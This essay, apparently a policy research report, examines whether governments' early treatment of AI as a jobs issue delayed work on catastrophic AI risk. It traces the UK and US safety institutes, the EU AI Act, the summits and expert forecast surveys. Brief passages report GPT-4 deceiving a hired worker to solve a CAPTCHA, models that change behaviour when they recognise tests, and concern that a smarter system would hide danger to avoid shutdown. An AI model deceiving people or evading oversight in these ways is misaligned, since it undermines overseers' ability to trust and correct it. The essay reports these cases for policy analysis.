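Adding up years of experience has some value, because a team of beginners could not have tested these models. But the total does not show how many people there were, or whether they worked full time. One researcher with ten years' experience adds as much as five with two years each, although five people can run more tests. The total also does not measure access to models, computing power, security clearance or the quality of the finished work. The starting figure covers only DSIT, so it leaves out any specialists at GCHQ or the Ministry of Defence. Experience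 did grow from three years to 50, but the increase looks dramatic largely because the starting figure was so low.

Sources disagree about when Rajkumar started. According to the taskforce's first report, he paused his PhD to join DSIT in April 2023. Only 16 months later, in August 2024, UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* reported that he had advised the department and its predecessor for two years, and quoted him saying the same. DSIT did not exist until early 2023, so he probably began advising the older department in 2022, perhaps part time, and moved to DSIT in April 2023.

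His work on computing fits this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* credits him with co-creating the government's supercomputing programme. Ministers funded the programme in March 2023, before he reportedly started at DSIT. But he may have joined that work later, and neither account says when he started in government. Either way, he was Donelan's policy adviser, not a member of a testing team.

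### The institute since 2023

The institute has grown into one of the largest government bodies of its kind. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute had £360 million in government funding. It can pay researchers below senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and some researchers had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. It still has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models.

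On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that its work "won't change", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. But the legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa argued in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that the institute now dealt only with security risks, and pointed out that it had removed references to "societal impacts" and "unequal outcomes" from its public material.

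The change seems to have affected work on fairness more than work on catastrophic risk. In 2026 the institute was still testing whether models could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It was also studying whether models recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which is directly relevant to loss of control.

Two of the people who built the taskforce took on wider roles in August 2025. Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser while keeping her post at the institute, and Ilott became interim head of AI at DSIT, responsible for the economic opportunities of AI as well as for the institute.

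In July 2026 the government announced that it would abolish DSIT and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026). It also announced a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* describes the new taskforce's purpose as growth, prosperity and the transformation of public services, which is close to the 2023 taskforce's original purpose. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving responsibilities again would bring uncertainty and "a loss of focus".

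### Whether the missing years mattered

The speed of recruitment suggests that the lack of experts before 2023 did little harm. Once Sunak wanted a research team, Hogarth assembled its core in 11 weeks. Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official who appeared with Clifford, said officials had worried about attracting the right people and were "pleasantly surprised". Companies and universities had spent years training these researchers, at little cost to the taskforce. A team hired in early 2017 might also have had the wrong skills, because Google researchers did not publish the transformer until that June.

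Sunak's agreement with the three companies promised "early or priority access" to their models, but nobody had settled what that meant. TIME reports that the government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. The companies refused, since the weights were their most valuable property. Officials then realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately conceded that the request had been a mistake. A government with more experience of testing might not have asked for the weights.

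Useful results took longer still. A week after the summit, Mian told MPs that he "would not say that it is fully operational", and that other scientists had yet to review much of the early research. In February 2024, almost eight months after Hogarth started, the institute reported that it had begun testing models before release. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three before their public launch.

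Meanwhile, companies had released powerful models without any such check. According to Clifford, OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and spent six months testing it, mostly with its own staff and a few outside contractors. He thought this was responsible, but said that private companies lack the knowledge to test for the most serious threats to national security. A British team formed after the 2021 strategy might have been ready to help.

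Such a team could also have recorded how quickly models were improving, as Whittlestone and Clark had proposed. Money and political will can bring in experienced researchers within weeks, but they can't recreate several years of missing measurements. The team could have started on the difficult question of what a test can prove as well. In 2023 Mian said there was still "a lot to learn" about evaluation. Cohen had told MPs that January that running many tests on a system would not help much if the worry was a catastrophe, because a system much smarter than people would avoid raising suspicion while they could still switch it off. The institute's later research on models that recognise tests addresses part of this problem.

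Before ChatGPT, companies would have had less reason to cooperate with an earlier team, and ministers might have neglected it as they reportedly neglected the Office for AI. By starting late, Britain therefore probably lost some months of testing and a longer period of monitoring and research. The British record for 2023 gives little reason to blame that loss on concern about jobs. The officials, advisers and MPs who explained what had gone wrong, or why they doubted the danger, cited ministers' lack of interest, how new the science was and how implausible they found the scenario.

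## 2023–2024: what Washington, Brussels and international bodies reused

Britain mostly needed researchers in 2023, and could hire them without a new law. American and European officials also wanted to compel companies to test their models or disclose information about them, which requires legal power. This section therefore looks mainly at statutes and bills to find the older concerns behind these efforts.

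### From voluntary promises to a reporting rule

President Biden began by securing promises from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which agreed at the White House on 21 July 2023 to test new models before release and share what they learned about risks. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, complained that the commitments applied only to models more powerful than the current frontier, in line with lobbying by companies such as OpenAI. He thought they largely let companies "off the hook" for the economic risks of systems they were already selling. If he was right, worry about future systems pushed economic concerns aside, which is the reverse of what the "delayed" claim describes.

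On 30 October Biden issued an executive order that gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the text of the order, defines these as large, widely applicable models that perform well, or could easily be made to, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples are helping non-experts to make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The order thus made a form of loss of control part of a legal definition, seven years after a White House committee had concluded that fears about general AI should have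 little impact on policy.

Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, their security, who held a model's weights, and how the model performed in tests, including any tests of whether it could copy itself or spread. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more computing than any company was then known to have used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. But no company needed permission to train or release a model.

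The authority for this came from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents direct industry towards military needs. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, noted the use of a "Cold War–era law". For a related rule on cloud computing companies, Biden relied on the national emergency over cyberattacks that Obama had declared in 2015. *House Document 118-75*, Biden's notice to Congress, explains that the rule would require companies to keep more records when foreign customers used American cloud services, including to train large models.

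Neither power concerned employment, but without them Biden would have needed a new law at a time when senators were still holding introductory meetings on AI. In July 2026, compulsory testing of advanced models before release was still only a proposal in Congress.

Concern about jobs shaped other parts of the order. Support for workers was the third of its eight principles. Biden wanted workers to have "a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining", and asked his economic advisers and the Department of Labor for reports on AI's effects. The Mercatus Center counted job displacement among the concerns that drove the order. That may be true of the order as a whole, but the reporting rule would have been just as lawful if the order had not mentioned workers.

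### What NIST brought to the American institute

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 supplied more of the technical material. The order took its definition of AI from that Act (U.S. Code, 2024), in which Congress had closely followed the OECD's 2019 wording. Reusing the definition avoided a debate over terms but had little other benefit.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guide Congress had requested in the 2020 Act, was more useful. NIST published it in January 2023. Biden gave NIST 270 days to write a companion for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. He also told the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure.

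But officials could not tell from a general guide whether a particular model was dangerous. The White House asked NIST for new guidance on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and for ways to measure dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. It told the Department of Energy to build tools to test for nuclear, chemical and biological threats. The tools had to work on existing systems and on "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do. The federal government had experience with weapons and standards to draw on, but much of frontier AI testing was new to it.

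The Commerce Department placed the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023. Its chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, was already NIST's chief AI adviser and had led work on the framework. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been a special assistant to the president for economic policy (both earlier titles are from NIST (2024)). According to the department, Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, called her "a driving force" behind the executive order.

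Kelly's appointment is the closest link between economic policy and the American institute. Her earlier post as an economic adviser is weak evidence that concern about jobs enabled the institute, because she might just as easily have come to AI through competition, consumer protection or growth as through its effects on workers.

As in Britain, older bodies contributed people who knew how government worked, while a specialist in extreme risks came from the research community. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* names Paul Christiano, who was also on the British taskforce's advisory board, as head of AI safety. It lists Mark Latonero, a former deputy director of the National AI Initiative Office, as head of international engagement, so at least one senior official moved from an early AI body to the new institute.

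As part of NIST, the institute had an established home but little money. VentureBeat reported in February 2024 that NIST had about 3,400 staff and a budget of just over $1.6 billion, and was known to be underfunded. The source of the institute's own funding was still unclear. Congress then provided an initial $10 million, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. That was about 0.6 percent of NIST's budget and less than a tenth of what Sunak had given the British taskforce, although the British money also had to pay for computing.

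For fiscal year 2025, Biden requested $65 million for Commerce to carry out the order, including the institute's work (IAPS's *AI Highlights from the Biden Administrations FY2025 Budget Proposal*). More than 80 organisations signed a letter from the Federation of American Scientists, the Center for AI Safety and another group asking Congress to fund NIST's full request. By then, people worried about extreme risks had a specific budget line to lobby for, which they had lacked in 2016.

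### Who led the Senate's forums

In autumn 2023 the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young hosted nine private "AI Insight Forums" in the Senate. Heinrich and Rounds headed the Senate AI Caucus, according to MeriTalk, so members of an existing AI group helped lead the forums. Young had sponsored the unsuccessful 2017 bill for a federal AI advisory committee. But it was probably Schumer, as majority leader, who was able to bring two-thirds of the Senate to the first forum.

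The forums also made up for unclear committee responsibility for AI. The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, explained that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". This problem would have existed even if no senator had ever worried about automation.

Jobs and catastrophe each had one forum. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, recorded who came to each and what they discussed:

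| | Workforce | Long-term risk |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 November | 6 December |
| Invited participants | 15 | 17 |
| From labour unions | 5 | 1 |
| Some of the participants | The economists Daron Acemoglu and Anton Korinek | The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell |

Jobs received more time across the series. The innovation forum covered job losses, labour was a major theme of the copyright forum, and a union president spoke at length in the session on national security. Of the 127 participants in the first seven forums, 13 came from labour unions.

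Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, divided the two-hour session on long-term risk equally between risks and solutions. Only two senators besides the hosts attended any of it. Schumer began by giving each participant up to 30 seconds to estimate the probability that general AI would lead to disaster. Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, gave a double-digit figure. Others said zero, and Russell observed that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the answer. He also felt that those who denied the risk had not explained how they would solve the control problem.

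So the senators paid more attention to jobs, but loss of control was still on their agenda. A witness from the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, took part in the session on long-term risk. Miller reports that participants there disagreed over whether general AI should be the main concern, and many argued that dealing with near-term problems would help prevent long-term ones. The White House made a similar claim about capacity in 2016.

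In May 2024, the four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group made more specific proposals on jobs than on general AI. They backed an existing bill under which the Bureau of Labor Statistics would measure automation's effects on jobs. For general AI, they asked committees to agree on a definition, estimate the likelihood and size of the risks, and then develop a policy. They also asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release. The jobs debate had produced a proposal that senators could pass at once, while the debate about general AI still needed basic analysis. This gives some support to the idea that years of attention to jobs left the government better prepared on jobs than on general AI, but it does not show that this attention held back work on general AI. Labour statisticians also had decades of practice at measuring employment,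 and nobody had comparable practice at measuring general AI.

The group called for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development, a target it took from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. It also put its advice on general AI under national security.

### What outlasted Biden's order

President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The repeal also ended the reporting rule, which depended on the order. The Defense Production Act is still in force, so another president could use it in the same way, but when a president can use a power without Congress, a successor can easily stop using it.

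The institute survived because it was part of NIST, which had its own legal mandate from 2020. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He wanted it to help American companies compete, while still testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In 2024 agreements with the institute, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised NIST access to major new models before and after release.

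In June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it asks companies to let the government examine new models for 30 days before the models reach "other trusted partners". Participation is voluntary, and officials select models by their cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency and the Treasury have leading roles, while NIST is mainly one of the agencies they consult. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. A few days later Trump asked for AI systems used in national security to be "steerable, and controllable", so control remained a concern, at least for the government's own systems.

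### How a European bill acquired rules for models

When ChatGPT came out, the European Union was already working on the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021 as a form of product-safety law. Under this kind of law, a manufacturer must show that a product is safe for its intended purpose. The Commission sorted AI systems by use and set strict duties for those it considered high-risk. It based these duties partly on the ethics guidelines from its High-Level Expert Group, including their requirements for human oversight and technical robustness. The Commission wrote no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose.

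The Commission listed employment among the bill's high-risk uses, but it had in mind software that selects job applicants or monitors staff. It was concerned about unfair treatment at work, and none of the bill's main duties dealt with job losses.

In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, was among the groups that asked for the draft to cover general-purpose systems. That November, Slovenia, then chairing the member governments' negotiations, added them, though mainly to exempt them. France proposed duties for these systems in the first half of 2022, and the governments agreed a version on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's release. So they had started work on the problem before ChatGPT made it urgent. At that stage much of the argument was about fairness between companies. For example, a small firm that built a recruitment tool on another company's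 model might have had to answer for the model's faults without being able to explain how it worked.

After ChatGPT broadened the argument, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to regulate foundation models themselves. France, Germany and Italy resisted in November, preferring codes of conduct, partly because they feared that rules would hold back European AI companies. Under a compromise negotiators reached in December, every provider of a general-purpose model would have to document it. Providers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

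The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American reporting threshold. In the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, legislators listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks. Loss of control entered European law through a bill that the Commission had designed for products such as medical devices and recruitment software.

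Without that bill, Europe would probably have acted much later. The Commission took 14 months to get from its February 2020 policy paper to a proposal, and the proposal took another 39 months to become law, in August 2024. At the same pace, a law begun in December 2022 would have come into force around May 2027. Fear of AI might have sped up the process, but the 2024 European elections would have interrupted it. Having a bill probably also gave supporters of rules for models more bargaining power, because governments that disliked those rules risked losing the whole Act if they refused to compromise.

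The bill's duties for high-risk uses did not suit general-purpose models, so negotiators had to give those models their own chapter, definitions and enforcement system. The existing bill helped mostly because it was already moving through the legislative process.

The Commission created the AI Office in early 2024 from an existing directorate for AI and digital industry, and the directorate's head, Lucilla Sioli, went on to lead the Office. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff. That total is a poor guide to how many people could test a model themselves, because it included lawyers, economists and administrators, and only one of the Office's five units specialised in AI safety.

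The duties on models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain's institute has no such powers, and the American institute never had them. Europe imposed its first duties later than Washington did, but a new leader can't cancel them alone in a day.

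### Why the summits began outside the older bodies

International bodies were also working on AI before 2023. The OECD adopted principles on AI in 2019, and the Global Partnership on AI began in 2020. Sunak nevertheless held a separate summit at Bletchley Park, and South Korea, France and India hosted later ones.

The organisers have not published a full explanation for holding a new summit instead of using the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, but membership is a likely reason. China, which signed the declaration at Bletchley, belongs to neither body. Including both leading AI powers would have meant admitting China to one of these bodies or holding a new meeting. The Global Partnership on AI also had no working group on safety, and creating one would have required its members' agreement. Sunak could choose the subject, guests and date of his own summit, which he had only a few months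 to organise after announcing it.

The countries at Bletchley also supported a scientific review of advanced AI, now called the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chaired it and the British institute provided its secretariat. The OECD nominated one member of the review's advisory panel, as did 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, so it contributed to the review but did not run it. The first full report, published in January 2025, covered both loss of control and AI's effects on the labour market, as the White House had in 2016.

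The OECD's role grew later. In October 2023 the Group of Seven rich democracies agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD then ran a system for companies to report how they followed it. In July 2024 the Global Partnership on AI merged its work with the OECD's. The older organisations were useful for common definitions and regular reporting, but less useful for quickly bringing China into a discussion of extreme risks.

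The future of work was one of five themes at the summit France hosted in February 2025, and safety came under another, called trust in AI. This is better evidence that jobs competed with safety for space on the agenda than anything at Bletchley. But the summit took place after 2023, and innovation and public services also took up much of the programme.

### The concern behind each inheritance

The table lists what officials reused and why governments had originally created it.

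| New effort | What officials reused | Original concern |
|---|---|---|
| American reporting rule | Defense Production Act | Military supply |
| American cloud computing rule | 2015 national emergency | Cyberattacks |
| US AI Safety Institute | NIST's staff, framework and 2020 mandate | Trustworthy AI and American leadership |
| Senate forums | AI Caucus members and a sponsor of the 2017 bill | Mixed, including jobs |
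| European rules for models | The 2021 AI Act proposal | Product safety and basic rights |
| European AI Office | A Commission directorate | Industry and regulation |
| International AI Safety Report | British institute's secretariat | Risks of advanced AI |

The European bill mattered most, because it led to binding duties that are still in force. The Defense Production Act saved the most time in Washington, but its effect ended with Biden's presidency. NIST's mandate achieved less at first but lasted longer. All three would have existed even if governments had never worried about automation. The European and American experience therefore supports the idea that older institutions and laws can help with new risks, but not the claim that concern about jobs produced them.

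The Senate is a partial exception, because Young and Maria Cantwell had promoted their 2017 bill partly as a response to changes in the workforce. Akin Gump's *“Group of Four” Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024) reports that Young joined the other three forum hosts in January 2024 in asking for the safety institute's $10 million. Cantwell, who by then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, backed the same request. Being interested in AI partly because of jobs may have helped prepare both senators to support a body that tests for catastrophic risk. But jobs were not the bill's first priority, and Heinrich, Rounds and Schumer supported the funding without having sponsored the bill.

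## Other explanations for the late start, compared across countries

The claim that treating AI as a jobs issue delayed policy on catastrophic risk also requires that governments would otherwise have acted sooner. That is doubtful if something else would have held them back anyway. The four main possible reasons are that experts thought general AI was decades away, no existing system could demonstrate the danger, few people were pressing governments to act, and officials were also occupied with growth, ethics and defence. These can all be true at once, and none rules out a smaller effect from treating AI as a jobs issue.

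### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, runs the longest series of surveys on the subject. Since 2016 it has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks some of them a similar question about every occupation. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates below are the years when the averaged curve reaches a 50 percent chance.

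| When AI Impacts asked | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The number of respondents in 2016 comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press. AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026. Only about 10 percent of the people it invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

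The predicted date for AI to be able to do every task hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, although the expected wait fell from 45 years to about 37 because six years had passed. Forecasters outside the field were no more alarmed. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* cites a 2022 survey of 33 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting political events, who gave general AI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2048. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a similar result from a survey in 2012 and 2013, with even odds by about 2040 to 2050. Officials who wrote that general AI was decades away were therefore reporting expert opinion accurately, and the White House had cited one of the earlier forecasts in 2016.

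The same researchers also gave governments reasons to prepare. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* ranks the paper as the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68 percent of AI researchers wanted the field to give safety more priority, up from 47 percent in a similar survey in 2016.

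AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) offers an explanation of how researchers could hold both views. It presented Stuart Russell's version of the usual argument for worrying about loss of control. About 82 percent of respondents thought the argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance. But 40 percent thought working on the problem at that time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only 27 percent thought it was more valuable. Many researchers thus agreed with the White House's 2016 conclusion that the problem was real but could wait.

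A distant date is a good explanation for a low priority, but a poor one for having no preparations at all. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that defence planners prepare for plausible contingencies without waiting for agreement on how likely they are. (Language models drafted most of the text of this RAND review, under human direction.)

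One result from the surveys also supports the "delayed" claim. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, yet the forecast date for occupations was later than the date for tasks, by 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap, though they suspect the wording of the questions. A government that asked experts about jobs could therefore have received a much more reassuring answer than one that asked about abilities. There is no sign that this happened in Washington, where the White House cited a forecast for general AI itself.

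### Forecasts and policy moved at different times

In Britain, policy changed before expert forecasts did, which suggests that the forecasts didn't control policy there. In September 2021, when surveyed experts still forecast a date of about 2060, the government gave the Office for AI its duty to assess long-term risk.

Forecasts then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. AI Impacts closed its 2023 survey on 24 October, six days before President Biden signed his executive order and eight days before the Bletchley Park summit. Rishi Sunak's taskforce was already hiring researchers by then. The survey result cannot have prompted any of this, so officials and researchers were probably reacting to the same events. Part of the difference between the surveys also depends on how AI Impacts asked the question. In 2023, respondents who were given a probability and asked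 for a year put even odds 17 years away, while those given a year and asked for a probability put them 34 years away. The shift was still real, because even 34 years was less than the combined estimate from 2022.

After 2023, forecasts and policy moved in different directions. By December 2024, according to Portfolio, the forecast date had come forward another five years, and the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power had risen from 5 to 10 percent. Weeks later President Trump repealed Biden's order, which the election explains better than any forecast. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, which follows individual forecasters, found that nearly all changes in 2025 were towards later dates and every change between January and April 2026 was towards earlier ones.

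Experts still disagree about when general AI will arrive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming it arrives at all. In a small poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, 22 percent said that general AI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. A minister who wanted a reason to wait could still cite a panel of experts who put general AI more than 20 years away. Yet governments now test models and the European Union can fine companies, so governments did not need experts to agree on an early date before acting.

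### Six months in which the danger became easier to show

In 2016 officials could only imagine the danger, because no AI system then in use could plausibly have resisted its operators. The cleaning robot that switches off its own vision was a thought experiment. Five events between November 2022 and May 2023 changed how officials saw the problem.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ministers could now use a general-purpose system themselves instead of only reading about one. GPT-4, a more capable model, followed on 14 March 2023. In a test before its release, GPT-4 claimed to have a visual impairment and so persuaded a hired worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. This was an observation about a real product, but it was weak evidence of danger because the testers had helped GPT-4 and also found it bad at copying itself without assistance.

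On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter raised job loss as well as loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, who had supervised the work on AlexNet, then left Google and said on 1 May that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. After that, it was much harder to dismiss the warning as ignorance of the technology.

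On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whom Sunak had met that month. Ministers who took the risk seriously could now cite the companies building the systems.

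In Britain, ministers announced their taskforce after ChatGPT but before most of the warnings, and made testing for danger its main job only afterwards. This order suggests that the government came to see AI as important because of ChatGPT and as dangerous because of the warnings. But only a few months separated the two decisions, and Sunak might have changed the taskforce's purpose because of GPT-4 alone.

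The danger was hard to show before 2023, and this fits the timing better than any other explanation because it accounts for so many governments starting at once. The weakness of this explanation is that governments had nobody to test the systems of 2020 and 2021, so they had not shown that those systems were safe, and Whittlestone and Clark thought that scaling laws already gave some warning. Waiting for a demonstration is also risky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes abilities that appeared suddenly. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. If a dangerous ability appears the same way, a government may have little time between the demonstration and the harm.

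### Growth, ethics and defence

Officials have limited time, and before 2023 most of the time they gave to AI went to promoting it. Canada announced its national AI strategy in March 2017, according to Dutton (2018) in *Building an AI World*. In the survey's second edition, Kung (2020) reports that the world's 15 largest economies all had a strategy or were preparing one by the end of 2019. Kung writes that countries took these steps so they could use AI to "drive growth and remain competitive".

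Governments in Africa focused on growth even after ChatGPT's release. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines the strategies of 13 countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches and other statements from 2023 to 2026. All of the strategies heavily emphasised development. Their discussion of risk concentrated on near-term problems such as disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and disruption to work, and most barely touched on longer-term ones such as the concentration of power or highly capable AI systems. Job loss was only one of these near-term concerns, so it can hardly have displaced the rest.

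Iluobe and Selvan suggest that growth had this effect partly because once a government sees AI mainly as a development opportunity, it starts to see safety as an obstacle. They find that a shortage of money for health and electricity doesn't fully explain why governments put off remote risks. Governments in richer countries could also have come to see safety as an obstacle. The study's evidence is limited because two people classified the documents by judgement, and countries that mostly buy AI from abroad have less influence over how companies build it.

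But attention to other subjects did not always reduce attention to loss of control. Britain took up general AI in a growth strategy, and an ethics panel in Brussels discussed the risk of losing control. Security had competed with safety for attention, but safety later became part of security policy, as the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute suggests. If limited attention explains the late start, growth is a more likely cause than jobs, because it took up more space in nearly every document.

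### Few people were asking for anything specific

In August 2017 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit, held a workshop in San Francisco on general AI and policy. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, 2017) lists 22 participants. Twelve came from six organisations concerned with advanced AI or catastrophic risk, including Malo Bourgon of MIRI, who spoke at the Senate's forum six years later. Three worked at Google or OpenAI, and none of the 22 listed a current government post.

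The participants estimated that general AI was between 0 and 80 years away, though the estimates of zero came from people who used looser definitions. Many gave considerable weight to dates less than 25 years away, but an official who checked their view against the 2016 survey would have found that most researchers expected a longer wait.

They also had no joint request to make. One argument they discussed was for building general AI sooner, because a system that arrived later would run on more powerful hardware and might improve itself too fast for people to intervene. Other approaches called for delay. Duettmann writes that the meeting was meant to start a dialogue, not to reach a consensus.

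The workshop fits what happened elsewhere, although its attendance doesn't show how many people were lobbying, and others shared these worries. The groups that wrote to the White House in 2016 asked mainly for research. In 2021, when groups asked the European Union to extend a bill to general-purpose systems, member governments were negotiating over the extension within months. The difference suggests that the lack of a specific proposal mattered at least as much as the small number of advocates.

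### Could the jobs question have caused the disbelief?

Defenders of the "delayed" claim have a good reply to most of these explanations. They can argue that governments relied on outside researchers' opinions because they had no experts of their own, and that they had none because they had classified AI as a matter for employment policy. If so, governments' late belief in the danger is not a separate explanation for the late start, because the automation framing caused it. The framing could also explain the lack of demonstrations, because a government with its own testers might have produced one.

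This explanation is partly right, in that governments did lack experts and opinion was a poor substitute for measurement, since survey answers changed with the wording of the questions.

The American record is harder to reconcile with it, because the officials who gave general AI a low priority in 2016 had left employment to a separate group. Hiring more experts might not have changed the advice either, because governments would have recruited from the field that AI Impacts surveyed, where many people still thought in 2022 that the problem could wait. The reply is more convincing if it concerns what the experts would have done, since a team that tested each new model might have noticed how fast models were improving, even if its members had arrived as sceptics.

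Three kinds of record could settle whether disbelief came from the framing:

- **Assessments by defence and intelligence agencies.** These agencies employed technical staff and had little reason to think of AI as a jobs issue. If their internal papers before ChatGPT also put general AI decades away, the framing isn't needed to explain why civilian officials did. If they were worried years earlier, the reply becomes much stronger.
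- **Rejected requests for staff.** An AI office might have asked for machine learning researchers and heard that its work was skills policy, which would support the reply. A refusal because the salaries were too high would not.
- **Officials' questions to their advisers.** If ministries asked only which occupations would disappear, the silence of their advisers on loss of control says more about the questions than about the evidence.

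Few such records are public. Comparing countries is a cruder test, but possible now.

### Eight countries compared

The table classifies each country's concern about jobs based on its main AI strategies and laws before 2023. This covers concern about job loss, wages or retraining, but not efforts to train more AI specialists. Concern is "high" if a labour ministry led or jointly led the national strategy, "medium" if none did but effects on workers were a main aim or part of a strategy or law, and "low" otherwise. The table dates each AI safety institute from the month the government launched or designated it, and gives its first host.

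| Country | Who led on AI before 2023 | Concern about jobs | AI safety institute and host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Economy, research and labour ministries | High | None by early 2025 |
| United States | White House science office | Medium | November 2023, NIST (Department of Commerce) |
| South Korea | Science and technology ministry | Medium | November 2024, a state electronics research institute |
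| France | Economy and research ministries | Medium | January 2025, the prime minister's defence and security secretariat |
| Britain | Business and digital ministries | Low | November 2023, science and technology ministry |
| Japan | Cabinet Office | Low | February 2024, an IT agency under the economy ministry |
| Singapore | Digital government office under the prime minister | Low | May 2024, a university research centre |
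| Canada | Innovation and industry ministry | Low | November 2024, innovation and industry ministry |

None of the seven institutes is in a labour ministry. This is weak evidence against a direct link from labour policy to AI safety, because testing models is technical work that a government could have moved to a science ministry even if concern about jobs had prompted it. Germany, the only country compared here where a labour ministry shared the lead and ran its own AI observatory, had not created an institute by early 2025.

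No government in the table had an institute before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, whether or not it had worried about jobs. Canada and Japan paid little attention to job loss, but they also started after that date. If treating AI as a jobs issue had been the main obstacle, the countries that did so least should have started well before the others. Britain is a partial exception, because it had little concern about jobs and gave an office a limited duty in 2021.

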